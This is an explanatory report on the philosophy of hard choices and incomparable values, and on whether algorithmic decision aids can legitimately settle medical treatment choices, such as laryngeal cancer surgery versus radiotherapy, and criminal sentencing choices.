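# Algorithmic decision aids and choices between incomparable values in medical treatment and criminal sentencing

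## Decision aids, values and the two cases

A decision aid is a system that gives a prediction, a score, a ranking or a recommendation to someone who has to choose, or that chooses in that person's place. Doctors use calculators that estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack. Transplant services use points to rank patients waiting for an organ. Courts in some places use risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Some aids are paper forms with points to add up, and others are machine-learning models, which derive a formula from past cases.

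Critics of algorithmic decision aids mostly ask whether they are accurate and whether they are biased. A different problem arises when a choice sets values against each other, such as longer life against the ability to speak, or the punishment of an offence against the offender's recovery. In some of these choices, which philosophers call hard choices, neither option is better than the other, but they are not equally good either. Scoring the options still gives an answer, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. This report is about whether that answer may legitimately settle the choice, and which decisions must stay with a person.

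"Hard" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bryce Goodman (2021) distinguishes hard choices from big ones, which are big because of their consequences. His examples of big choices include which treatment to give for a disease and how long to sentence someone for a crime. A big choice need not be hard, such as marrying the person one loves, and a small one can be, such as choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia. The seriousness of surgery or prison therefore doesn't by itself rule out using a score, because many serious choices have a best answer that a good prediction helps to find.

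### Predicting, ranking and choosing

A decision aid can predict a fact, such as whether a patient will have a stroke within ten years. It can rank options or people, as a transplant list does. Or it can choose the treatment or sentence, with no further act of judgement.

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that a prediction has an effect only through a policy or a decision rule, and that the two are judged by different standards. A prediction is judged only by its accuracy, whereas a decision is good or bad relative to some goal. If *p* is the predicted risk and *t* a threshold, the rule "act whenever *p* ≥ *t*" turns the prediction into a decision, but the accuracy of *p* does not determine what *t* should be.

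In medicine, the 2026 US guideline on blood lipids recommends lipid-lowering drugs once a patient's predicted ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke reaches 5%, as Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. In sentencing, Virginia uses a form called the Nonviolent Risk Assessment to decide which people convicted of drug and property offences are eligible for an alternative sentence, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*.

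The American guideline recommends treatment for a patient whose ten-year risk is 6%, but between 3% and 5% it calls treatment reasonable after a discussion between clinician and patient. Under a new rule, a statin, the standard cholesterol-lowering drug, is also reasonable for selected adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is under 3% if their thirty-year risk is at least 10%. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports estimates by Sayed, Peterson and Navar for US adults who have no atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease and take no lipid-lowering drug. Of these adults, 41% are now eligible to be considered for a statin, up from 26% under the 2018 guideline, an increase of nearly 25 million people.

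The thirty-year rule was the largest cause of the increase, though the guideline's new risk calculator also contributed. About 16 million people have a high thirty-year risk but a low ten-year one. The people who wrote the guideline decided that the longer horizon should count, so the increase didn't require any change in these patients' arteries. They had evidence for this decision, since lifetime exposure to risk factors predicts disease better than one measurement late in life, but that evidence doesn't determine how much risk justifies decades of daily tablets. Someone had to judge that, and patients now see the result as a percentage.

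Aids that make the choice themselves are rarer, but they have defenders. In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) considers software that analyses a convicted person's case and delivers the sentence. He finds this permissible in principle, because a well-designed system would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do. Goodman, by contrast, holds that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. Their disagreement is more about sentencing than about software, because Thomsen's argument requires a just sentence for the system to approximate. If there are cases where neither of two sentences is better and they are not equally good, those cases have no single just sentence to approximate, and a more accurate system doesn't help.

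### Values without a common unit, options without a ranking

People often confuse the idea that two values may lack a common unit with the idea that two options may be impossible to compare, partly because they use the same word for both.

The first idea comes from Greek geometry. A square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of length √2, which cannot be expressed as a ratio of whole numbers. This means that no unit, however small, goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal. The Pythagoreans measured only with whole numbers and their ratios, so for them the two lengths had no common measure. Real numbers later supplied one, as the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. But even without a common measure, anyone could see that the diagonal was longer than the side.

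Chang recommends calling two values incommensurable if no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale is one with units, like a thermometer. If pleasure and fairness are incommensurable, it makes no sense to say that fairness is worth 20 units more than pleasure, or three times as much. It may still make sense to say that one option is better than another. Suppose one treatment gives a patient thirty more years with a slightly hoarse voice and another gives two months with a perfect voice. The first is better for nearly any patient, and we can see this without an exchange rate between months of life and clarity of voice. Chang describes two ways in which one option can be better without a cardinal scale. The options may be ranked with no measure of the distance between them, or the distance may have a rough size that can be given only as a range, because any precise number would be false.

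Incomparability is a stronger claim than the lack of a shared cardinal scale. Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains that incomparable options share no cardinal scale, because on such a scale one would be higher or the two would be level. But options can lack a shared scale and still be comparable, like the side and diagonal of a square. *Problems of Incommensurability*, which works through the allocation of scarce health care, likewise treats the lack of a common unit as an important but not sufficient condition for comparison to fail.

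Chang insists that one thing can be better than another only with regard to something, which she calls the covering consideration. Two treatments may be easy to compare for survival and perhaps impossible to compare for how well the patient's life will go. A tool that ranks treatments by expected survival can be right about survival, but a hospital that reads the ranking as "best treatment" has changed the covering consideration.

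Writers use the words "incommensurable" and "incomparable" differently. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses them interchangeably to describe two things when neither is better and they are not equal in value. Chang keeps them apart, and counts six ideas that have been called "incommensurability". One is Isaiah Berlin's idea of values that people cannot fully realise together, such as justice and mercy. Other writers use "incommensurable" for any difficulty with comparing. Here *incommensurable* applies to values and means only that they lack a common unit, while *incomparable* applies to options and means that no comparison holds between them. A *hard choice* is any choice in which neither option is better and they are not equally good, whatever the explanation. Incomparability is one of several possible explanations. Chang's own is that the options are "on a par", which means they are comparable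 but neither is better and they are not equal.

### The patient and the burglar

Two invented cases recur in this report. In the first, a woman has a tumour of the larynx, the part of the throat that holds the vocal cords. The tumour has fixed the cords in place but has not grown far beyond them, so doctors classify it as stage T3. Surgeons can remove the whole larynx, but she would then breathe through an opening in her neck, lose her natural speech and need to learn another way of producing a voice. Radiotherapy would let her keep her speech. Her other illnesses rule out chemotherapy. Her doctor tells her that of a hundred patients like her, about 54 are alive five years after surgery and about 41 after radiotherapy.

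McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, put this dilemma to 37 healthy volunteers: 12 firefighters and 25 managers and executives. At that time, about 60% of patients survived three years after surgery, compared with 30 to 40% after radiation. The researchers' analysis indicated that roughly one volunteer in five would choose radiation to keep their voice. That proportion deserves little trust, because the sample was small and the volunteers were only imagining the illness. But the study makes it plausible that people given the same survival figures choose differently.

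Treatment has since changed, which is why the invented patient cannot have chemotherapy. *Open partial or transoral laryngectomy*, a review of current surgery, cites a 2023 meta-analysis of T3 tumours that found five-year survival of 54.2% after removal of the larynx, 52.7% after radiotherapy combined with chemotherapy, and 40.8% after radiotherapy alone. *Total laryngectomy vs. non-surgical organ preservation in advanced laryngeal cancer* (Pfuetzenreiter, Ferreron and colleagues, 2024) also found no significant difference in overall survival at stage T3 between surgery and treatment that spares the larynx, though surgery did better against the more advanced T4 tumours. Across the advanced cases it pooled, lasting trouble swallowing was more common among patients who kept the larynx. Many real patients therefore face a messier choice than the invented patient does. *Definitive Chemoradiotherapy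 Versus Total Laryngectomy Followed by Postoperative Therapy* (Ozkaya Akagunduz, Bozkurt Vardar and colleagues, 2026) describes that choice as balancing control of the cancer against breathing, swallowing and voice.

The 13-point gap in the invented case is less certain than it looks, because doctors probably give radiotherapy alone to frailer patients, who would do worse on any treatment. Better studies could reduce this uncertainty about facts, but the woman would still have to decide how much her voice matters to her.

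In the second case, a man has broken into an empty house to pay for drugs. The judge can send him to prison for twelve months or impose a community order, a sentence served outside prison under supervision, with drug treatment as a condition. Prison marks the seriousness of what he did to the householder and keeps him away from the public for a time. The community order gives him a better chance of overcoming the addiction that led him to burgle. The court's risk assessment tool estimates the probability that he will reoffend.

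This judge sits in a legal system that leaves both sentences open, which is no longer the normal position in England and Wales. Under the UK Parliament's *Sentencing Act 2026*, a court that imposes a term of twelve months or less must suspend it unless exceptional circumstances justify immediate custody. The Sentencing Council's *Amendments to sentencing guidelines following the Sentencing Act 2026* (2026) records that this presumption applies to convictions from 22 March 2026. It has exceptions, including one for an offender who was already under a community order when he committed the offence, so some English judges will still face the burglar's case much as described here.

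The Prison Reform Trust's *Presumption to suspend short sentences comes into force* (2026) welcomes the change and cites Ministry of Justice evidence that people on community orders are reconvicted less often than people who serve short sentences. The Trust is a campaign group, and comparing the rates alone can mislead because judges may imprison those more likely to reoffend. But suppose the evidence is sound. The judge's choice would then be easy if reoffending were all that mattered. It is a candidate for a hard choice only because she must also consider what punishment the burglary deserves, and reconviction rates have no bearing on that.

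### What it means to settle a choice legitimately

To *settle* a choice is to fix which option someone takes. An aid can do this formally, when a statute or hospital protocol ties the outcome to the aid's output, or in practice, when people who are free to disagree with it seldom do. Chang notes in *Human in the Loop!* that a judge who receives a machine's estimate may ignore it, treat it as "settling the matter", or do something in between. An aid labelled "advisory" could be used in any of these ways.

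It is hard to tell from outside whether sentencing guidelines influence judges. In Virginia, for example, the guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who departs from them must give written reasons. In its annual report for 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission counted 17,866 cases and found that judges had followed the guidelines in 81.4% of them. That rate could mean that the guidelines influence judges, and having to write reasons only for departures would help explain why. It could also mean that the judges would have passed similar sentences anyway.

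A choice is settled *legitimately* when someone entitled to make it does so in a way that those affected can reasonably be asked to accept. A software firm that picks the risk threshold for a hospital fails the first condition, even if the threshold is sensible, because nobody gave the firm that authority. A legislature has the authority to set sentencing rules, but it would fail the second condition if it wrote a rule that lengthens sentences for people from poor districts.

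*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) defends a different test. Whoever provides the support must offer a justification, always provisional, that convinces the people they advise, and must look for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. The paper applies this test to COMPAS, a risk score for judges that rests on hidden assumptions, and calls the tool illegitimate because relevant criticisms of it stayed out of view. The requirement to look for objections is a good one for anyone who has to approve an aid. The requirement to convince is weaker than it sounds, at least in sentencing, where the provider has to convince the judge rather than the defendant.

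### The questions for an approver

Someone on a hospital board or in a court administration has to approve or reject each of these aids. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that people in this position work through a series of written questions, built around whether the algorithm validly predicts what its makers claim. An approver needs those answers. Where values conflict, an aid can pass on validity and still settle something that it shouldn't, so the approver has further questions to answer:

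1. Is the choice hard, or does the person choosing merely lack a fact that would make it easy?
2. Which value judgements sit in the score's weights and thresholds, and who put them there?
3. If the choice concerns one patient, does the aid leave room for what that patient cares about?
4. If several patients need the same organ, so that someone has to come first, who may fix the order and on what grounds?
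5. In sentencing, does an estimate of reoffending crowd out the other purposes of a sentence?
6. Could the designers build an aid that reports a hard choice, where the present one returns a single number?
7. What do doctors and judges actually do once they have the output in front of them?
8. Which decisions does the law reserve for a human being?
9. Which choices should stay with people whatever the law requires, and with which people?

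## How to tell a hard choice from an uncertain one

To find out whether a choice is hard, an approver has to work through it with the people who face it. They first collect the missing facts, then drop any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. They try what philosophers call the small-improvement test last, because anyone who tries it too early will mistake a gap in knowledge for a hard choice.

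The woman with the tumour of the larynx can still learn more before she chooses. If a better study cut the 13-point gap in survival to three points, she might choose radiotherapy easily. She can also listen to people who have learned to speak without a larynx, and ask patients who kept theirs about swallowing. Nobody can tell her whether she will be alive in five years. Both options carry that uncertainty, so she is choosing between two sets of odds, and the choice can be hard even if the odds are exactly right. It may look easy in hindsight if she was going to live only two years either way, because she would then have done better to keep her voice.

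Dropping the inferior options is simpler. If the hospital also offers an older form of radiotherapy with lower survival and more damage to the voice, a patient can reject it without weighing survival against voice.

### The small-improvement test

Joseph Raz imagines someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would have to beat the musical one, and that seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reasoning back to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets it out for two options, A and B, an improved version of A called A+, and a covering consideration V. In slightly different words, it runs:

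1. Judged by V, neither of the two options, A or B, beats the other.
2. Judged by V, the improvement makes A+ better than A.
3. Even with the improvement, A+ still doesn't beat B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

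V has to stay the same throughout. Chang warns against sweetening an option with something that may be irrelevant to the comparison, such as a dollar or a beach holiday. For the woman, V is how well the treatment serves her life as a whole, so a higher chance of survival is a fair improvement, unlike a gift voucher.

Suppose a patient is choosing between surgery and radiotherapy. Her doctor asks which is better for her, and after thinking it over she says neither is. He then asks her to imagine that 56 patients in 100 survive the operation instead of 54. If she now says surgery is better, the two were equally good or nearly so, and a small advantage can decide between them. If she agrees that this is a better operation but still doesn't think it is better than radiotherapy, she has a hard choice. The improvement must be large enough to matter to her, so if two extra survivors don't, the doctor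 should try four. Even when the choice is hard, she will choose surgery once enough patients survive it, perhaps 90 in 100.

The judge can apply the same test to the burglar's case. He supposes that drug treatment under the community order would start tomorrow rather than in six weeks, and asks whether the order would then be better than prison, given all the purposes of sentencing. If neither sentence is better even then, the original two were not equally good.

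The test assumes that "better" and "equally good" are transitive, meaning that whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone could instead keep completeness, the assumption that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. The woman's answers would then make surgery at 54 and surgery at 56 each equal to radiotherapy, even though surgery at 56 is better than surgery at 54, so transitivity would fail. The test therefore shows that her judgements contradict the two assumptions taken together, and deciding which one to give up requires a further argument. The joint contradiction is what matters to an approver, because a score in which a higher number means better and a tie means equally good assumes both.

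### Why neither option seems better

The simplest explanation of a positive result is that one treatment is better and the woman doesn't know which. Forrester (2022) defends a view of this kind in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*. Epistemicism is the theory that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot locate. On this theory, some exact number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, though nobody could discover it. Flanigan and Halstead argue that if epistemicism is true, the options in small-improvement cases are comparable.

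A pair of suitcases shows the appeal of this view. A traveller lifts one in each hand and can't tell which is heavier. Someone slips a paperback into the left one, and she still can't tell. Her answers follow the same pattern as the patient's, yet either one suitcase is heavier or they weigh the same. The test therefore works only if the person judges that neither option is better, rather than that she can't tell which is better. People easily say that neither is better when they are entitled to say only that they can't tell.

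Chang has two replies. The first is that we ourselves have authority over some questions. A diner who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie may find neither tastier, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. There is no hidden fact about which is tastier to her. Chang says the same of a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. Her second reply is that choosing requires only practical certainty, which is enough confidence for what is at stake. A person can be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen lights without going back to check, and she can likewise be sure enough that neither option is better.

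The replies are more convincing for choices about dessert than for choices about cancer treatment. The woman has authority over how much she values speech today, but less over how she will feel after a year without a larynx. Epistemicists add that people can misjudge even their present states. Chang herself accepts that practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher, as they are in both cases here. The judge has no special authority over what the burglar deserves. Ignorance therefore remains a serious explanation of why both choices seem hard, especially the judge's.

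Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, deny that hard choices, in the sense used here, exist. They defend the principle that whenever any comparative expression, such as "taller", "more creative" or "better", applies to two things, one of them has at least as much of the quality as the other. The formal version covers only things that are at least as *F* as themselves, which excludes things the word doesn't apply to, such as the number four in the case of "tastier". They argue that several plainly valid inferences depend on this principle and that giving it up has absurd consequences. Linguists who study comparatives widely assume it, as Dorr and colleagues note in a companion paper, though many philosophers reject it.

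Some of their arguments start from a claim they call Strong Monotonicity, that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. This seemingly trivial claim can rule out incomparability. Suppose that radiotherapy is incomparable both with surgery that has 54 survivors and with surgery that has 56, and that surgery is a good treatment at 56 survivors but not at 54. Radiotherapy is either good or not good. If it is good, it is better than surgery with 54 survivors. If it is not, surgery with 56 survivors is better than radiotherapy. In either case, radiotherapy is comparable with one of the operations, which contradicts the initial assumption.

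*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers the arguments that rest on Strong Monotonicity. Someone who believes in incomparability could deny that Strong Monotonicity holds for things that are good in very different ways, or deny that "good" has a boundary sharp enough to fall between 54 and 56. Both denials have drawbacks, but so does complete comparability. It implies that at least one of the woman's three judgements is false, so its defenders must explain why all three seem true to a careful person. The obvious candidate explanations are ignorance and vagueness.

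John Broome attributes hard choices to vagueness. One can compare radiotherapy with a series of imaginary operations whose survival rates range from very low to very high. Surgery is better when its survival rate is very high, and radiotherapy is better when that rate is very low. For some operations in between, it is not true that surgery is better, nor that radiotherapy is. Raz would say that both claims are false in these cases, while Broome says that they are neither true nor false, like the claim that a man with thinning hair is bald.

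Broome relies on what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then it is true that *x* is better than *y*. Suppose Raz is right about surgery at 60, so that it is false that either treatment is better. Since "better" is vague, there should be borderline operations higher up, say at 70, where it is neither true nor false that surgery is better. But it is false that radiotherapy is better than surgery at 70, because it isn't better even than surgery at 60. The principle then implies that surgery at 70 is better, so there are no borderline cases. Broome concludes that if a comparative is vague, there can't be a range of cases like Raz's, where it is false that either option is better.

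The Stanford Encyclopedia lists counterexamples to the collapsing principle from several philosophers. Suppose two hospitals are alike except that one has a garden, and it is unclear whether a garden counts towards how good a hospital is. It is false that the hospital without the garden is better, and it isn't false that the one with the garden is better. The principle therefore implies that the hospital with the garden is better, even though the meaning of "good hospital" leaves that question open. Defenders of vagueness have another argument that doesn't need the principle. Everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains the test, we don't need stranger relations between options.

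Raz takes the woman's answers at face value. He concludes that neither treatment is better, that they aren't equal, and that they don't compare in any other way. He also argues from human relationships. A man offered money to leave his wife for a month is usually indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being capable of it. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also lends little support to incomparability in medicine, where people do give up some chance of survival to keep their voice, and nobody thinks they misunderstand what a voice is.

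Chang denies that any two bearers of value are incomparable, a position she already held in her 1997 thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*. Her main argument, the chaining argument, compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, but it also applies to the larynx case. Radiotherapy is obviously better than an operation that only ten patients in a hundred survive, so the two are comparable. The argument then adds one survivor at a time. Chang's premise is that a small difference in one dimension cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, surgery and radiotherapy are still comparable when 54 survive, and since the test has ruled out better, worse and equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, parity. Critics have questioned whether the argument is sound. It uncomfortably resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something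 else, so a single grain is still a heap.

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines the relations between options by what a reasonable person may prefer. One option is better if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. This explains the test. Every permissible ordering of the treatments puts surgery at 56 above surgery at 54, but some put radiotherapy below both and some put it above both. So the improvement makes surgery better than it was, but not better than radiotherapy. However, the account gives little guidance on where the limits of permissible preference lie, which is most of what is argued about in a courtroom.

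### What each explanation permits

These theories agree about the woman's answers but differ on what she may do next and on how much work is left for a decision aid.

| Explanation | What the chooser may do | What an aid could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Find out more, then act on the best guess | Evidence about which option is better, if any exists |
| Vagueness | Settle on a sharper meaning of "better" and apply it | Consistent use of the meaning that someone has chosen |
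| Incomparability | Pick either, with a coin if she likes | Nothing that a coin couldn't |
| Parity | Commit herself to one | Facts about both, leaving the commitment to her |
| Several permissible preferences | Follow her own preference | A check on what she prefers |

Complete comparability has no row of its own, because it says that a ranking exists without saying how anyone could learn it.

Ignorance seems to be the most promising explanation for anyone selling an aid, because a better system might supply information the patient lacks. That information could include survival rates, which the woman can learn more about and should have before running the test. But on the epistemicist view, she is also ignorant of where the boundary of "better" falls, and no amount of evidence can reveal it. Even a system trained on every larynx operation ever performed could only improve her estimate of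 survival, without helping her locate that boundary.

Picking at random sounds irresponsible, and some theories of rational choice forbid it because they count a choice as justified only when the chosen option is at least as good as the others. No choice between incomparable options meets that standard. Amartya Sen's weaker standard requires only that no available option be better than the chosen one, and both treatments meet it. A familiar objection is that Sen's standard can permit a series of choices that leaves someone with a worse option than she started with. Suppose the woman has a place with a surgeon whose patients survive in 56 cases out of 100. She switches to radiotherapy and later switches back, but by then only the surgeon with 54 survivors still has a place. Sen's standard allows both switches. Broome thinks this is puzzling only if she hasn't changed her mind about her earlier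 choice. Others reply that someone who keeps switching has failed to grasp what made either option worth choosing.

Chang's remedy is for a person to commit to one option when the reasons that the world supplies run out. She thinks this commitment can create a further reason for that option, which then counts against drifting back. Anders Herlitz objects that procedures with a second step like this one break Basic Contraction Consistency, a plausible rule of rational choice. Roughly, the rule requires that an option someone may choose from a long list remain choosable when other options are removed. Breaking it makes losing sequences of choices possible again, although Herlitz allows that extra conditions on the second step might prevent them.

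Chang objects that treating hard choices as vague makes them too easy. If it is indeterminate what the woman should do, she may settle the matter however she likes, which leaves unexplained why she lies awake over it. Tenenbaum, in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, argues more generally that various theories of incommensurability fail to explain why some of these choices are hard. Broome would say that a zone of vagueness can be wide and can matter a great deal. A patient who decides more precisely for herself what "better" means may do so with anguish. If a software firm decides for her that it means five-year survival, she doesn't go through that anguish, but she also loses her authority over the decision.

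An approver has to decide before philosophers settle these questions, but can notice when a supplier has assumed an answer. A firm that promises that more data will eventually show which treatment is best for this woman assumes that such a fact exists and that data can reveal it. The approver should ask what observation would show that the firm's ranking of the two treatments was wrong. If the firm can name one, the choice was probably hard because a fact was missing. If the firm can only point to the weights it chose, more data won't help.

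### When people would rather flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied indecision by asking American workers on an online platform which of two patients should get a kidney. They described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of child dependents. In their first study, 60 people had to choose a patient from each of 15 pairs, while another 62 could also answer that they would flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, about 30%.

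A designer who counts each coin flip as a tie, with half a vote for each patient, will probably understate people's preferences. For one pair of patients, 54 of the people who had no option to flip a coin chose the first patient and six chose the second. Among those who had the option, 22 chose the first patient, five chose the second and 35 flipped. Counting those flips as ties gives the first patient a 64% share, compared with 90% among people without the option. Many of those who flipped probably had a preference that they would have acted on if pressed. Across all 15 pairs, the favourite's share differs less, at 77% with the option and 83% without it. McElfresh and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but their test pools many answers from each person, which tends to overstate significance.

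One of their examples especially counts against treating a coin flip as the sign of a hard choice. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those allowed to flip a coin did so. No values conflict here, because if drinking counts at all, the heavier drinker is worse in one respect and better in none. An approver would therefore have removed this pair before reaching the test. The participants who flipped may have thought one drink a week too trivial to decide who lives, or they may not have wanted the responsibility.

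For a second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people 40 random pairs each, with the coin available, and asked which mathematical model best fitted each person's answers. Each model gives every patient a utility *u*, a number for how strongly the participant favours that patient, and adds a threshold λ:

- In a difference model, a person flips when |*u*(A) − *u*(B)| is no greater than λ, so the patients seem too close.
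- In a desirability model, she flips when both utilities are above λ, so both patients seem too deserving to turn away.
- In a conflict model, she flips unless one patient beats the other by at least λ on every feature.

The researchers left out 26 people who never flipped. Of the remaining 106, the difference model fitted 29 best and the desirability model fitted 22 best. A neural network, which fits answers without explaining them, fitted 30 best. The conflict model, which is the closest to a clash of values, fitted nobody best. This is weak evidence against hard choices, because the researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person and tried only one formula for conflict.

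The larger difficulty is that all of these models give each person a complete underlying ranking of the options. Suppose that a participant flips a coin whenever two options differ in utility by less than λ, and that λ is 1. If her utilities are 10 for A and 10.4 for B, she flips. If an improvement then raises A to 10.8, she flips again. Someone facing a hard choice would do the same, but in her case one option is better each time, first B and then A, and the difference is too small for her to tell. McElfresh and colleagues also identify this difference model with Chang's parity, which seems a mistake. Options on a par can be as unlike as Mozart and Michelangelo, so parity can't consist in being too similar to tell apart.

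Interviews get closer to people's reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the public to imagine advising a hospital committee on kidney allocation. Six voiced uncertainty about their judgements, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. Four changed their minds about what mattered while explaining themselves. Most liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but could say only which weighed more, not by how much. Several decided difficult pairs by a single feature. One person who admitted to indecision chose by years of life gained, and another, who thought the pluses and minuses cancelled out, chose by time on the waiting list. So a firm answer doesn't show that a choice was easy.

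Wavering over time is equally ambiguous, because a person might vary when choosing between two options on a par, or just when tired. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave the same pairs of options to 30 people in one study and 82 in another, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, people repeated their usual answer over 99% of the time when the pair was uncontroversial and 86 to 88% of the time when it was contested. They had to confirm each choice and went back to change fewer than 2% of them, so accidental selections explain little of the variation. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar pattern among 404 people, who changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to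 have simplified how they decided between sessions, while others varied without any visible pattern.

Giving people a button for indecision is useful, but it isn't enough to interpret their indecision correctly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports that several language models chose to flip a coin far less often than people did when given the option. A researcher looking for hard choices would ask the same person to choose between patients A and B, and on another day between B and a version of A with a slightly stronger claim, with all the medical detail the person could want. She would also ask everyone who flipped the coin whether they thought the patients were equal, couldn't tell which had the stronger claim, thought neither claim was stronger, or didn't want to be the one who chose.

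## How a score puts different values on one scale

A score can represent only the first of those four answers, that the patients are equal. Designers of decision aids still put numbers on such options, and they can score the case of the woman with the larynx tumour in a few lines.

Suppose a firm offers her hospital a tool that recommends surgery or radiotherapy. The firm rates each treatment from 0 to 1 on two objectives. Surgery gets 0.8 for survival and 0.3 for speech, while radiotherapy gets 0.6 and 0.9. (These are ratings on the firm's own scale, not survival rates.) The tool then adds the ratings up, giving survival a weight *w* and speech the remaining 1 − *w*:

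- Surgery totals 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*.
- Radiotherapy totals 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.3*w*.

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.75.

| Weight on survival | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.650 | 0.690 | Radiotherapy |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.675 | Tie |
| 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.660 | Surgery |

Surgery is ahead by 0.2 on survival and behind by 0.6 on speech, so the recommendation depends on whether a point of survival is worth more than three points of speech. A larger trial might correct the survival ratings and so change this threshold, but no trial could show whether the weight of survival relative to speech should be above or below it.

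In a small-improvement test where better surgical technique raises surgery's survival rating to 0.82, the tie at *w* = 0.75 becomes a lead for surgery, by 0.690 to 0.675. At *w* = 0.70, radiotherapy leads both before and after the improvement. No value of *w* reproduces the answers of a patient who judges both times that neither treatment is better.

Weighted sums can also miss some reasonable compromises whatever the weights, as Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. This defect is unrelated to hard choices. Suppose a third treatment rates 0.7 on survival and 0.5 on speech, which makes it better than radiotherapy on survival and better than surgery on speech. Radiotherapy has a higher total than this compromise whenever *w* is below 0.8, and surgery does whenever *w* is above two-thirds. These ranges cover every value of *w*, so the tool will never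 recommend the compromise, though a patient might well want it.

Using the same weights for everyone also causes problems when the right ranking depends on context. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shows that if two options keep the same ratings but must rank in opposite orders in two contexts, no weighted sum that ignores context can produce both rankings. For example, if a patient refuses surgery, radiotherapy must rank first for her, even though neither treatment's rating for survival or speech has changed.

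### Where value judgements enter a tool

The weight is the easiest value judgement to find. Designers make others when they choose which outcome to predict, how to rate it and where to put a threshold, and when they decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

The designers of a tool first choose which outcome it will predict. A tool for cancer patients might predict survival at five years, or survival with a working larynx, and these can favour different treatments. A tool for courts might predict any new conviction or only a violent one. The burglar could get a high risk score if the tool counts shoplifting, but a fairly low one if it counts only violence.

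Somebody then has to turn the outcome into a rating. The firm gave surgery 0.3 for speech, but someone who knows patients who talk comfortably through a valve might give it 0.5, which would lower the tipping point from 0.75 to about 0.67. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, warn more generally that equal differences in a measured feature need not be equal differences in value. A tool that rates speech by the percentage of words listeners understand would treat an improvement from 10% to 50% the same as one from 60% to 100%, though the first is probably worth more to a patient.

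A threshold implies a judgement about how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Let *m* be the harm of failing to treat someone who needed treatment and *f* the harm of treating someone who didn't. If *p* is the probability that a patient needs treatment, then treating does less expected harm than not treating when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*f*, or equivalently when *p* > *f*/(*f* + *m*). A doctor who treats everyone above 5% is therefore acting as if one missed case were as bad as 19 needless treatments. This calculation is too simple for statins, which prevent only some heart attacks, but any threshold still implies some ratio of this kind.

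The same formula applies to a court that imprisons people only to prevent crime. If it imprisons everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%, it treats imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended as just as bad as releasing someone who does. A court that considers the first mistake ten times worse should set the threshold at about 91%. Both courts could use the same risk assessment tool, with equal accuracy.

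### The argument from completeness

Several philosophers conclude that an optimising system cannot represent a hard choice at all. Their argument runs:

1. To optimise, a system needs a single objective that gives each option a number.
2. Of any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal, so a single objective ranks every pair of options.
3. In a hard choice, neither option is better and the two are not equally good.
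4. Therefore no single objective represents a hard choice correctly. A system that optimises one will treat the choice as a clear preference or as a tie.

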